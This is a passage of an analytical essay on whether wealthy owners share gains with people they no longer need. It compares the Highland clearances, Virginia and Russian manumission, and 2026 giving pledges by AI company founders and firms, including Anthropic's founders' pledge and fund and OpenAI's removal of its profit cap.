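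The chiefs may have delayed after Culloden because nobody had yet offered them enough money to abandon their sense of duty. This fits the timing better than the idea that duty outlived the need for soldiers, because rents and removals increased when the markets grew. On the Glengarry estate, rents rose from £732 in 1768 to £4,184 in 1802, and the first large removal came between 1786 and 1788.

The chiefs also now mixed with southern aristocrats, many of whom had income from mines or growing towns, and spent heavily to keep up. Their wish for esteem worked against the tenants, because their new peers admired fine houses more than a large following. When Samuel Johnson toured the region in 1773, before most of the sheep arrived, he already found landlords who treated their people mainly as a source of rent.

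### Kelp, regiments and the ships to America

Landlords soon found new uses for their tenants, in kelp-making and the army. Workers gathered and burned seaweed to make kelp, an alkali used by the soap and glass industries. This took a great deal of labour, and by 1815 it employed 25,000 to 30,000 people in the western Highlands and islands, according to Devine. Cameron reports that nearly 75,000 Highlanders joined the army between 1756 and 1815. Landlords raised regiments from their estates by promising land in return for service, so many families believed they had earned their farms within living memory.

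In the west, landlords broke up the old shared farms and laid out crofts, which were small individual holdings. They often made the crofts too small to live on so that tenants would have to take paid work. One writer of the time estimated that a crofter needed 200 days of work a year away from his holding to keep his family out of destitution.

Many Highlanders preferred to leave, and nearly 30,000 emigrated to North America between 1763 and 1815. Landlords tried to stop them by lobbying for a law, passed in 1803, that set standards for passenger ships and so raised the cost of the voyage. Cameron writes that the landlords hid their real motives behind humanitarian concern for the passengers. The Earl of Selkirk thought Highlanders would do better in Canada and organised their passage. Richards writes that fellow landowners attacked him because they did not want to lose their people.

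Some landlords may have worried sincerely about the ships, but their views on emigration changed when the price of kelp collapsed. After the war with France ended in 1815, manufacturers could buy cheaper alkali from abroad, and later from chemical works. Kelp sold for around £10 a ton in 1810 and £3 13s. in 1828. The army needed fewer recruits, and cattle prices fell too. When a parliamentary committee looked into emigration in 1825 and 1826, the Highland landowners it interviewed generally recommended emigration as the only feasible answer to poverty and overpopulation. Parliament repealed the 1803 law in 1827.

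This was only partly hypocrisy, since the crofts could not support the people on them without kelp. But landlords had created those crofts to supply themselves with labour, and had made it harder for crofters to leave while wages were good and land in America was cheap.

### Sutherland and the richest family in the Highlands

Sheep farming needed very few people. Devine gives the usual ratio as one shepherd to 600 sheep. To survive the winter, the sheep also needed the low ground where people grew their food. Devine writes that tenants quickly "ceased to have much economic value".

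The best-known removals took place on the estate of Elizabeth, Countess of Sutherland, which covered more than half of the county of Sutherland. She inherited the estate and its large debts as a baby. In 1772 its managers planned fishing villages for tenants they wanted to move from the interior, but they did not have the money to go ahead. In 1803 her husband inherited the Duke of Bridgewater's canal fortune, which made him one of the richest men in Britain. This wealth made possible the great clearances, which began a few years later, when many of the old leases had run out.

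Between 1807 and 1821 the estate's managers moved nearly 10,000 people out of the inland valleys, according to Cameron. Devine estimates 8,000 to 9,000. The number of sheep in the county rose from about 15,000 in 1811 to 130,000 in 1820. At one shepherd to 600 sheep, about 220 shepherds could have looked after them all.

The managers resettled many of the tenants on the coast, where they were supposed to live by fishing and other trades. Richards describes how James Loch, the estate's commissioner, defended the policy in print in 1816 and 1820, arguing that the family knew how to solve Highland poverty, had the money to do it, and provided for everyone it moved. The countess believed that her plans were good for her tenants and could not understand why they complained.

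Patrick Sellar, who carried out some of the harshest removals and became a large sheep farmer himself, drew a lesson from his own family's rise in the world after a landlord evicted his grandfather. He also thought Gaelic-speaking Highlanders were an inferior race. After an old woman died following an eviction in 1814, he stood trial for culpable homicide and was acquitted.

In the countess's case, internalized concern is hard to separate from self-interest. She seems to have wanted her tenants to prosper, and the plan she thought would help them also promised her more rent. The tenants had no lease, vote or other means of making her reconsider. An owner can care about people and still do them great harm if she decides what is good for them and nobody can overrule her.

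The county's population was still growing in 1831, so the policy did not empty it at once. But most of the new industries in the Highlands failed after 1815, and Devine notes that the estate's population later fell rapidly.

### The famine of 1846

By the 1840s most crofters in the west lived mainly on potatoes. Blight ruined the crop in 1846 and kept returning for about ten years, putting up to 200,000 people at risk of starvation. *Famine, Relief and Resistance* (Arnaud 2022) explains that Scottish law gave able-bodied adults no right to poor relief. Landlords therefore had little legal duty to help, which makes the famine a useful test of what they would choose to do.

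They responded very differently. The Duke of Sutherland, the countess's son, paid for relief and effectively forbade his managers to evict people to make them emigrate. James Matheson, who had made a fortune in the Far East and owned the island of Lewis, spent £33,000 in three years to support his tenants. That equalled about a sixth of the fund of the Central Board, the main relief charity. Two landlords from old families, Walter Frederick Campbell on Islay and Norman MacLeod on Skye, went bankrupt after helping their tenants. The Mackenzies of Gairloch reportedly refused to evict anyone during the clearances, even though their estate was losing money.

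Campbell, MacLeod and the Mackenzies are the best evidence of internalized concern in the history of the clearances, because they had little to gain and lost a great deal.

Other landlords could have helped but did not. According to Arnaud, Colonel John Gordon of Cluny, who owned the island of Barra, pressed the local poor relief board to refuse assistance. The government offered loans so that landlords could employ their tenants on drainage work. Arnaud writes that few landlords took the loans at first, and that landlords mostly misused the scheme to settle rent arrears.

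Some of the help that landlords gave was a response to government threats and bad publicity. Charles Trevelyan, the senior Treasury official in charge, refused to subsidise landlords but insisted that nobody should starve. Relief officers inspected estates, and the government threatened to recover its costs by selling land and published some of the correspondence. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the House of Commons discussed the charges against particular landowners and their replies in March 1847. By mid-1847 the chief relief officer thought Gordon had improved.

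Relatively few people starved in the Highlands, unlike in Ireland, and this contrast is one of the main questions in *Climax of Clearance* (Devine, 2023). Landlords probably deserve part of the credit. Elizabeth Grant, who grew up on a Highland estate and lived on an Irish one during the famine, wrote in her diaries that Highland landlords organised much of the relief in Scotland (University of Edinburgh, *Memoirs shed light on Irish famine*). But far fewer people were at risk in the Highlands than in Ireland, and the Central Board had £209,376 to spend on them.

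The Board made people work for their food. A man who built roads or drains received a pound and a half of meal a day, and from 1848 only a pound if officials thought he lacked enthusiasm. Arnaud writes that the early schemes were meant more to make people work than to build anything useful, and that contempt for supposedly lazy Highlanders influenced the policy. In an 1846 letter quoted by the heritage website Glen Discovery, Loch, who still worked for the Sutherland family, wrote that some distress ought to reach its tenants because it was "the only thing that will induce them to work".

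People who had lost their food to a plant disease had to prove that they were not lazy before they could eat. This makes it less certain that rich people would stop worrying about idleness if machines did all the work. However, Loch and the Board could at least point to jobs in the Lowlands, whereas a fully automated economy would have no such jobs.

### Paying people to go away

The Board closed in 1850, while the blight continued. Landlords feared that Parliament would give the able-bodied poor a right to relief at landlords' expense. Cameron says this gave them an obvious reason to clear "surplus" people from their estates. Landlords helped around 10,000 people emigrate to what is now Canada between 1846 and 1856, and Devine puts the total who had help from landlords or charities at about 16,000. Many of these emigrants would have been evicted whether or not they accepted a free passage.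 Cameron also cites Devine's count of 23 major clearances in those years, which is probably incomplete. In 1850 Gordon removed 132 families from Barra.

Landlords who must support whoever lives on their land have a financial reason to remove them. Unlike California's billionaires, who could try to escape a tax by moving away, a Highland landlord could escape a poor rate (a local tax for poor relief) by making the poor move.

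Debt made matters worse for tenants. More than two-thirds of Highland estates had changed hands by the end of the 1850s, mostly because their owners could not pay their debts. An indebted landlord was under pressure to replace his tenants with a sheep farmer who paid more rent. If he sold the estate, the buyer usually came from outside the Highlands, felt no obligation under dùthchas, and could afford to ship people abroad. If he went bankrupt, trustees ran the estate and had a legal duty to his creditors but none to his tenants. A landlord who ruined himself by feeding his tenants might therefore leave them with a landlord or trustees who cared less about them.

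Richards notes that newspapers had reported evictions for decades without persuading the government to stop them. Then in the 1880s crofters on Skye occupied land and fought the police, and the government sent troops and set up a royal commission. In 1885 crofters gained the vote and voted out most of the landlords who represented Highland seats in Parliament. The Crofters Act of 1886 gave them security of tenure and a way to have fair rents set. Cameron points out that it did not give them more land, which they needed most. But it gave legal force to part of a claim that landlords had been free to ignore for more than a century.

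### Did the landlords have a choice?

Historians still argue about how far economic necessity excuses the landlords. James Hunter, quoted by Richards, blames their pursuit of money to fund "fashionably lavish lifestyles". Michael Fry replies that they were no greedier than landlords elsewhere, that the Highland population rose during most of the clearances, and that many emigrants left on their own initiative. Rosalind Mitchison complained that the subject was "heavy with myth".

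Fry is right that not every emigrant was a victim of eviction. According to a review in the London Review of Books, Devine observed that Ireland, Norway and Scotland had the most emigrants relative to their populations, and many Scottish emigrants came from outside the Highlands. But population growth is a weak defence of the landlords. Landlords had kept people on their estates while kelp was profitable, and a family that moved from an inland farm to half an acre by the sea still counted in the census.

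After 1815 the western Highlands had more people than their farms could support, and the potato famine showed how dangerous that was. Richards, quoted in Dublin Review of Books' *Cruelty, Grievance, Denial* (2007), calls the clearances the "most rugged and painful" of many attempts to solve the problem of keeping a population on poor land. Devine thinks landlords increasingly saw no workable alternative to sheep. Even a generous landlord might have had to help many tenants leave.

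The earlier removals are much harder to excuse as necessary. Glengarry's rents were rising fast when he cleared his first tenants, though partly because of inflation, and the Sutherlands were enormously rich. Even if the land had to go to sheep, a landlord could have let it to a sheep farmer and given the people he displaced a share of the higher rent. Many landlords felt they could not afford to, partly because they had run up debts living like southern aristocrats.

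### From lairds to AI owners

The most hopeful difference between the landlords and AI owners is that the landlords had debts. Campbell and MacLeod had to choose between supporting their tenants and keeping their estates, while the Duke of Sutherland could feed his tenants and stay rich. AI owners would probably be able to share without losing their wealth, as he could.

His mother had the same fortune and still cleared the valleys, which is a reason not to rely on this. Rich owners may have ambitious plans, and other people may be in the way. Sheep needed the same low ground that people farmed, and AI owners might similarly want land and energy that people need to live.

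Highlanders whose landlords no longer needed them could also find work in Lowland factories or on farms in Canada and Australia. If machines could do people's work everywhere, those people would have nowhere to go for work. They would be in a weaker position than the Highlanders, but AI owners would also be unable to end their obligations by sending people elsewhere, which was the landlords' cheapest option.

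The government did not reliably side with the tenants, and its soldiers had helped to put down protests against the sheep. But it monitored the famine and was more powerful than any landlord, so it could threaten to sell Gordon's land. If AI owners became more powerful than governments, nobody could put the same pressure on the worst of them.

Dùthchas was a centuries-old custom, and it still failed to protect most tenants once landlords could earn more without them. People who lost their jobs to AI would have no such custom to rely on, only what the present owners say and feel. Those owners will eventually die or sell. A founder might feel responsible for the people her company had replaced, but whoever bought her shares would get the income without the obligation, unless the law tied the obligation to ownership, as Parliament did for the crofters in 1886.

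## Slaveholders and serf owners who were allowed to free people

Highland landlords cleared tenants who no longer earned them much, but slaveholders in Virginia and nobles in Russia owned people who earned them a great deal. Some of these owners said openly that owning people was wrong. A 1782 law allowed Virginians to free enslaved people by deed or will, which is called manumission. An 1803 law allowed Russian nobles to free serfs, the peasants tied to their estates, and give them land to farm. Neither law required owners to free anyone, so the results show how often owners acted on their principles when it was expensive.

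### Virginia after 1782

Under a law of 1723, a Virginian who wanted to free someone had to convince the governor and council that the person had earned freedom through meritorious service. Fewer than 25 people were freed this way before the American Revolution, according to Our American Revolution's *The Business of Freeing a Slave in Virginia*. An act of 1782 required only a witnessed document recorded in the county court, and freed people could stay in the state. Colonial Williamsburg's *A Future and a Hope* explains that former owners had to support anyone they freed who was over 45, unfit or not yet an adult, but owed the others nothing.

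The historian Eva Sheppard Wolf sampled manumission papers from eight counties and estimates that owners freed about 10,000 people under Virginia's 1782 manumission act (Gellman 2007, *Gellman reviews Wolf, Race and Liberty*). Other estimates are as high as 20,000. Virginia had almost 300,000 enslaved people in 1790 and 400,000 in 1810 (University of Wisconsin, *The Virginia Manumission Act, 1782*). The number freed was therefore equivalent to between 3% and 7% of the people enslaved in 1790, while the enslaved population grew by about 100,000, at least five times the number freed.

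Many of these people were freed in return for money or work. Some owners let enslaved people keep what they earned from extra work, and sold them their freedom once they had saved enough. *Manumission in Nineteenth Century Virginia* (Bodenhorn, 2010) cites an earlier study in which a tenth of Virginia's manumission papers recorded such a purchase. The average manumitter in that study owned fewer than ten people and freed three, and manumitters rarely gave a religious or moral reason. In other cases a relative who was already free bought the person and then freed them. An owner could also promise freedom in several years' time and get hard work in return until then.

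Bodenhorn's own data cover 745 people whom Virginians freed between 1792 and 1865. Taller people, men and people of mixed race were freed at younger ages. Bodenhorn argues that the strongest and most skilled could save or bargain for their freedom sooner, which suggests that owners were rewarding effort more than acting out of charity. But some of the mixed-race people may have been their owners' children, and his data can't separate the two explanations.

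Wolf found that most owners acted on principle only in the first decade. From the mid-1790s they mainly used manumission to reward particular people or keep them loyal. *The Revolutionary Virginia Manumission Law of 1782* (Voorn, 2020) found a similar change in six counties around Petersburg. Owners there recorded about 18 deeds of manumission a year up to 1792 and six or seven a year over the following decades. The early deeds often mentioned natural rights. In 1783, for example, Joseph Hill wrote that no law, "moral or divine", gave him a just right to own his fellow creatures. Of the 561 manumission documents Voorn counted, 30% were wills, which singled out a favourite for good service more often than deeds did.

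### Russia after 1803

The Russian decree began with Count Sergei Rumyantsev, who asked Emperor Alexander I in 1802 for permission to free some of his own serfs. Alexander extended the permission to all landowners. According to the news site NeMoskva (2025), he asked for yearly figures because he wanted to know how much privilege the nobility would give up.

Russian landowners freed very few of their serfs under the decree. By the end of Alexander's reign in 1825, 163 landowners had freed 36,846 male serfs, according to Timofeev's 2019 study of the decree in practice, *Практика освобождения крестьян в вольные хлебопашцы в царствование Александра I*. Russian officials counted only males, so the number of people freed was perhaps twice as large. Another count, which includes serfs whose freedom the treasury bought, reaches 47,153. NeMoskva reports that this larger figure was less than 0.5%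 of all serfs, and that the share was still no more than 1.5% in 1861.

Most of the 163 landowners freed fewer than a hundred serfs each, but three magnates together freed about two-fifths of the total. Only 18 of the 163 asked for nothing in return. The others wanted money or labour, usually for themselves or their heirs and occasionally for a hospital or school. Rumyantsev had expected this, telling the emperor that landowners already made large profits by selling individual serfs their freedom, and would gladly free whole villages if it paid better than selling them.

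In 1810, for example, Lieutenant Petr Roslovlev signed an agreement under which his 1,014 male serfs would pay him 200,000 roubles and take over a debt of 75,000, or about 271 roubles for each man and boy. After taking the first payments, he changed his mind and sent the money back. The serfs refused to accept it and appealed to the Senate. The government made him keep the agreement, whereas nobody can make a billionaire keep the Giving Pledge.

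Some owners freed people only at their own death, so the loss fell on their heirs. Nikolai Kuzmin signed papers that would free 40 serfs when he died and give them land. He died in 1812, and within days his sisters went to court, arguing that he hadn't followed the official procedure. The Senate eventually ordered the serfs returned to the sisters, and the State Council didn't decide in the serfs' favour until 1824.

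People at the time mainly blamed the paperwork for the decree's failure, though Timofeev thinks nobles also did not want to lose the income. Every contract needed the emperor's approval, and the owner had to part with land as well as people. Virginians only had to visit the county court and could keep all their land, which may help explain why they freed a larger share of the people they owned. But the paperwork can't explain why so few of the Russians who completed it freed anyone without payment.

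### Carter, Washington and Jefferson

The best-known Virginians who called slavery wrong did very different things about it. The figures below come from Bodenhorn, except Carter's and Washington's. Washington's is from the Manumission Project's *Notable Manumissions*.

| Owner | People held | People freed | Had children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Carter III | about 500 | most of them, by deed, in stages | yes |
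| George Washington | 123 | all, by will | no |
| Thomas Jefferson | about 200 | 8 | yes |
| Patrick Henry | about 100 | his will let his wife free one or two | yes |
| John Marshall | 90 at his death | 1 | yes |

Carter was one of the richest men in America. In 1777 he fell ill with a fever and believed that he had seen God, according to Colonial Williamsburg's *Robert Carter III* (2025). He became a Baptist, and by 1788 he was writing that "tolerating Slavery indicates great depravity". In 1791 he filed a deed that would free more than 450 people in stages. He then leased land to many of them, sometimes turning away white tenants to do so.

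Nearly all the outside pressure on him was against freeing people. An anonymous letter compared him to a man who burns down his own house without caring whether the fire spreads to his neighbours. He had sent two sons away to school so they would not grow up around slavery, and the Bill of Rights Institute's *Robert Carter and Manumission* says he helped his sons set up other businesses. Some of his family still tried to stop him. To make sure the plan went ahead, he sold everyone still waiting for freedom to an antislavery preacher for one dollar. Some of his heirs challenged the deed after he died, and Virginia's highest court upheld it in 1808.

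This is one of the clearest historical cases of internalized concern, although Colonial Williamsburg points out that Carter was also tired of being a planter. Freeing people let him leave that life, so it may have felt like less of a sacrifice to him than it would have to his neighbours. Before 1791 he had ordered his overseers to stop physical punishments, but he never fired the ones who ignored him.

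Washington's will freed people only after he and his wife, Martha, had both died, so he gave up nothing during his lifetime. Martha freed them early, about a year after his death. Abigail Adams, who visited her, wrote that Martha did not feel safe among people who would be free as soon as she died. The will expressed Washington's principles, but its timing gave Martha a more selfish reason to free them early.

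Jefferson supported the 1782 act and favoured gradual emancipation, but he never put an emancipation bill before the legislature. The eight people he freed were all light-skinned and of mixed race, and some were probably his children by Sally Hemings, whom he owned. He died deeply in debt, and his family sold most of the people he had owned. His debts partly excuse him, because the 1782 act protected creditors' claims, but he had kept spending heavily on his house.

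A better defence of Jefferson is that he wanted a law to free everyone, and one owner acting alone could not end slavery. Players in the Becker Friedman Institute's experiment similarly voted for a transfer to the poor but would not give alone. The defence is weaker for Jefferson than for them, because one person's gift hardly changes the poverty of a large group, while an owner who freed 200 people would have ended slavery for those 200.

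The same gap between opinion and action appears in Russia. Timofeev cites a count of 493 proposals about serfdom written during Alexander's reign, 180 of which would have abolished it. Some of the writers may have owned no serfs, so this number can't be compared directly with the 18 landowners who freed people without payment. But writing against serfdom was evidently much more common than giving up serfs.

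### Which believers acted?

Religious converts seem to have freed their slaves more often than people with a general belief in liberty, largely because some churches told them exactly what to do. Virginia's Quakers came to insist that members free their slaves, and expelled those who refused. The Methodists ordered their members to do the same in 1784, but many resisted, and the church had dropped the rule by the early 1800s. Baptist churches also became more tolerant of slavery as they tried to attract wealthier members, and Carter left his Baptist church for another church.

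A Quaker who freed people may therefore have been following his conscience or trying to stay in his church. In Harvard GSAS's *Between Slavery and Liberty*, Wolf stresses the influence of community, including who an owner's friends were. When the Methodists stopped enforcing their rule, their members lost an outside reason to obey it.

Belief in natural rights clearly moved some ordinary owners, such as Joseph Hill. But manumission deeds record only the owners who freed people. To know how well the belief predicted action, we would also need to count the owners who shared it and freed nobody. George Mason, who spoke against slavery at the convention that wrote the American constitution, was one of them.

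People could also use the idea of liberty to defend slavery, because a belief in freedom leaves much more room for interpretation than an order to free your slaves. More than 1,200 Virginians petitioned the legislature to repeal the 1782 act, according to the American Social History Project's *Virginians Petition to Prevent the Emancipation of Slaves*. They argued that they had fought Britain for the right to control their own property.

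Having heirs made manumission harder but did not rule it out. Washington had no children to disinherit, but Carter freed people despite having many. Joseph Williams, a Virginian who made his will in 1787, arranged to free one man but put his wife and creditors first. He left a girl and a child to his wife, ordered the sale of a man named Jack to pay his debts, and promised another man, Toby, freedom and 30 acres after his wife's death.

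In Russia, by contrast, debt could be a reason to free people, because serfs would pay for their freedom. Many of the Russian owners were widows or other women without another steady income, and Timofeev thinks they wanted the regular payments. These are individual cases and guesses about motive, so they can't show how much heirs or debts mattered on average.

### Why Virginia changed the law, and how bondage ended

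In 1806 Virginia's legislature required people freed from then on to leave the state within a year. Officials could re-enslave and sell anyone who stayed longer. An owner could still free a man, but the man might have to leave his wife and children behind.

Bodenhorn writes that the reasons are not fully understood. The free black population had grown from about 3,000 in 1780 to almost 30,000, and many white Virginians did not want free black neighbours. They were also frightened by the revolution in Haiti, where enslaved people had overthrown their owners, and by the discovery in 1800 that an enslaved blacksmith named Gabriel was planning a revolt. Temperley, in a review also titled *Race and Liberty in the New Nation*, adds that enthusiasm for the American Revolution's ideals was fading. Voorn also points to the spread of cotton, which was raising the value of enslaved workers.

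Historians disagree about how much the new law mattered. Voorn thinks it practically ended the 1782 act, but Bodenhorn cites research showing that owners in the city of Petersburg freed people at nearly the old rate after 1820, and that courts there let almost everyone who applied stay. Either way, Virginia's owners used the law to make it harder for one another to free people. AI owners might likewise make it harder for one another to give if one owner's gifts made the others look stingy or led the public to expect more from them.

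Virginia's legislature debated gradual emancipation again in 1831 and 1832, after Nat Turner's rebellion, but did not enact it. Slavery there ended only with the Union's victory in the Civil War and the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished it nationwide in 1865. By then, Virginia's slaveholders had been allowed to free people for more than 80 years.

Alexander II ordered the emancipation of Russia's serfs in 1861. The country had just lost the Crimean War, and he told Moscow's nobles that it was better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait for it to abolish itself from below. According to EBSCO, he aimed to preserve the autocracy. The state compensated the landowners and charged the peasants for their land over decades. Timofeev thinks disputes like Roslovlev's had already led officials to stop believing that enlightened nobles would free their serfs voluntarily.

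### Freeing people and feeding them

Freeing people was very expensive for owners. According to Temperley, Virginians had more capital in enslaved people than in anything except land. Moon explains that serfdom let Russian nobles take much more from peasants than they could have got from free tenants or workers. But a small share of AI owners' wealth might be enough to support people they did not need. The low rates of manumission therefore probably understate how willing the rich would be to provide for others if it were cheap.

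Virginia offers some evidence that cost affected whether owners freed people. Owners freed an exceptional number of people in Accomack County, where tobacco farming had collapsed. The fiercest petitions against manumission came from counties that still depended on tobacco and enslaved labour.

Other differences make the record look too encouraging. Owners often freed people in return for money or as a reward for work, and people replaced by AI would have neither money nor work to offer. A freed man in his twenties could also earn his own living, so his former owner lost an income but took on no new expense. Someone who could not find a job because AI had replaced them would need support for life. Slaveholders also did the harm themselves, often to people they knew by name. Most people think we have a stronger duty to stop harming someone than to help a stranger, and most owners did not meet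 even the stronger duty.

The difference in cost is probably the largest of these, so the 3% in Virginia is a poor forecast of how many AI owners would share. Many owners who had already said slavery was wrong still freed few people or none, which is more worrying.

Enslaved people too old or sick to work were the closest equivalent to people whom AI had made economically superfluous. Freeing them cost an owner nothing and could save him the expense of feeding them. Virginians worried that owners would abandon such people to the county poorhouse, and the 1782 act made former owners responsible for them. In his will, Washington told his heirs to feed and clothe the old and the sick for as long as they lived, and his estate was still paying for some of them in the early 1830s. His executors had a legal duty to carry out the will, and the estate could easily afford it.

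## What the owners of AI companies have promised

Several owners of AI companies have promised to give away fortunes far larger than Washington's. But unlike his executors, most of them could legally change their minds. The table shows the main promises as of late November 2026.

| Promise | For whom | Can the giver take it back? | Who controls the money | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's seven founders: 80% of their shares | Undecided | Yes | The founders | 4.6 million of Dario Amodei's shares are in charitable accounts |
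| Anthropic: 5% of its shares, in a fund | Perhaps nonprofits or "specific populations" | The company owns the fund | The company | No payments announced |
| OpenAI Foundation: 26% of OpenAI | Humanity in general | No, the Foundation owns the shares | The Foundation's board | $40.5 million in grants by December 2025, and $1 billion promised in 2026 |
| Elon Musk: one SpaceX share per child | American children | Yes, until he hands them over | Musk, then presumably the children's families | Nothing yet, due in 2027 |
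| Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan: 99% of their Meta shares | Now mainly scientific research | Yes | The couple | About $4 billion for basic science by late 2025 |

### Anthropic's founders

The seven founders of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, each hold about 240 million shares. Together they own roughly 10% of the company, according to *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote that all seven would give away 80% of their stakes. Anthropic repeated the pledge in its October prospectus. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company described the pledges there as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. They are not legally binding, and the founders have not said when they will give or to whom.

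The pledge became much more valuable when Anthropic listed its shares on the stock exchange in November. This table shows what the pledge and the company's own fund would be worth at four share prices, assuming that the founders still hold all the shares they had in October.

| Share price | Founders' 80% | Company's fund |
|---|---|---|
| $58.90, the last private sale | $79 billion | $50 billion |
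| $83, the listing price | $112 billion | $70 billion |
| $97.17, the close on the first day | $131 billion | $82 billion |
| $87.64, the close on 23 November | $118 billion | $74 billion |

The founders promised a share of their stakes rather than a fixed sum, so the pledge grows as fast as their fortunes do. Most signers of the Giving Pledge have gained wealth faster than they have given it away, but a founder who kept this promise could not do that with her Anthropic shares. She would still be very rich, since the 20% of her stake that she kept would be worth about $4 billion at the listing price.

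The founders can't be blamed for having given little so far, because they, like other shareholders in newly listed companies, have agreed not to sell or transfer most of their shares, in their case for up to a year. But Amodei has already put 4.6 million shares, about 2% of his holding, into donor-advised funds. He can still vote those shares but no longer owns them. His gift shows that a founder could make part of the pledge irrevocable before the listing.

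The founders' motives seem mixed. Amodei wrote in a January essay that people getting rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic effects. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) quotes his fear of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". In the January essay, he also told billionaires that if they didn't support a well-designed tax on wealth like theirs, they would get a badly designed one from a mob. That warning appeals to fear of outside pressure, though he also made a moral case for such taxes.

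Better evidence of Amodei's internalized concern dates from before he was rich. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) mentions a blog post he wrote in 2010 for GiveWell, which recommends charities, about his own donation. He was then a little-known scientist with nothing to gain from voters or regulators. The post is evidence about only one of the seven founders.

Many of Anthropic's founders and staff have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it will do the most good. Effective altruist donors often give to global health and AI safety. They would be more likely than most billionaires to help people in poor countries, but a clerk in Manila who lost her job might still get nothing, because a donor could reasonably choose to help a child at risk of malaria instead.

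The founders could give away most of their money without losing much power. Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), explains that a company formed by the founders holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. According to Sataua, a founder keeps a say in how to use those votes as long as she keeps 2% of the ordinary shares she had at the listing, so she could give away the other 98%.

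This arrangement removes one common reason for not giving, because a founder who needs her shares to control a company will be reluctant to part with them. It also means the pledge would spread the company's wealth but not control of the company. If the founders later changed their minds about sharing the company's profits in other ways, the recipients of their gifts could not outvote them.

### A fund that belongs to the company

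In October 2026, Anthropic announced its own gift, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which holds 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company. The board can add another 2% stake each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline, which Canelakes reports is the listing price. The first increase would come at $124.50 a share. If the board approved it, the fund would be worth about $148 billion, more than twice its value at the listing price, after a 50% rise in the share price.

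Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or "direct distributions to specific populations", such as workers affected by AI. This is one of the few promises by an AI company that mentions paying people directly. But the company has not said who would qualify, how much they would get or when payments would start. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell, says in eNCA's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) that it may be hard to identify the people AI has affected. She thinks such payments should add to unemployment insurance and retraining, not replace them.

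The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, not a charity. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that, unlike a private foundation, the fund has no minimum payout and can disclose less. The article adds that Anthropic gets no tax deduction until it passes shares to a public charity, so an immediate tax saving can't be the reason for the gift.

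Anthropic's reason for this choice is flexibility, which could benefit people without work. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that such a company can make payments to individuals that an American charity could not. But he said the announcement "reflects more of an intention to do things in the future". Anthropic has moved its shares into a company that it also owns, and until the fund gives something away, nobody outside Anthropic has a claim to them.

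Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, accused Anthropic of "trying to curry public favor while still holding control". *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy* (Pillai, 2026) similarly argues that AI companies give to protect their reputations, because they expect people to hate them for destroying jobs. If that is the main motive, Anthropic's generosity depends on the public's ability to hurt it through boycotts, protests or votes. Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the fund but said he wouldn't get too excited until he saw evidence of what it did.

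About half of Anthropic's employees also take part in a scheme in which the company matches the shares they pledge to charity, at three to one for those who joined early and one to one for newer staff. Canelakes cites an estimate that, at $95 a share, employees have pledged $23 billion in shares and the company would add another $53 billion. That is almost 5% of Anthropic. Adding the company's fund and the founders' pledge of about 8% brings the total to nearly 18%, a little less than the "roughly a fifth" that Anthropic says will go to the public good. The founders can revoke their pledge, which is almost half of the total.

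Anthropic has already committed much smaller sums. In November it pledged $50 million for charities in the San Francisco area, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, a winter shelter and two other organisations. It has also committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million to a programme that places people early in their careers at nonprofits.

### OpenAI's vanishing profit cap

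OpenAI is the best test so far of whether an AI company will keep its promise when doing so becomes expensive. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 it needed far more money for computing than donors would give, so it set up a company under the nonprofit's control and limited how much investors could make. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower limits for later ones. Everything above the limits would belong to the nonprofit.

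Under OpenAI's cap on investors' profits, an early investor who put in $10 million and whose stake earned $5 billion would keep $1 billion. The nonprofit would get the other $4 billion to spend for the benefit of humanity. Such profits seemed very unlikely in 2019, so the cap could hardly affect anyone. As they became more plausible, OpenAI reportedly agreed to let the cap rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would have doubled it in about four years.

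In October 2025 OpenAI abolished the cap. Investors and employees now own ordinary shares with no limit on what they can earn. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of 26%, then worth about $130 billion. It would get more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold over 15 years, but OpenAI did not say how many.

A simple model shows what the Foundation gained and lost. Let *K* be the most that all the investors and employees could have received under the caps, and let *V* be the total that the company eventually earns for its owners. If the others are paid first, the nonprofit's income is:

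- under the cap: *V* − *K* if *V* is greater than *K*, and otherwise nothing
- after the restructuring: 0.26*V*

The Foundation's 26% is worth more than the cap would have been if *V* is less than about 1.35 times *K*, and worth less if *V* is higher.

| Total earned by the company | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Share after the restructuring |
|---|---|---|
| half of *K* | 0% | 26% |
| *K* | 0% | 26% |
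| 2*K* | 50% | 26% |
| 10*K* | 90% | 26% |
| 100*K* | 99% | 26% |

The model leaves out the extra shares the Foundation might receive, and the Foundation's 26% stake will shrink if OpenAI sells new shares to others. But it shows that the restructuring made the Foundation richer if OpenAI is merely very successful, and much poorer if OpenAI comes to earn a large part of the world's income. People without work would most need the money in the second case, which the cap was designed for.

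OpenAI's defence is that *V* would have been much smaller with the cap. The company needed enormous sums for computing, and some investors had made part of their money conditional on a restructuring. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote in May 2025 that the cap had made sense when a single company seemed likely to dominate advanced AI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. If OpenAI had fallen behind them, the nonprofit might have owned most of a company worth very little. This is a serious argument, and nobody can show what would have happened if the cap had stayed.

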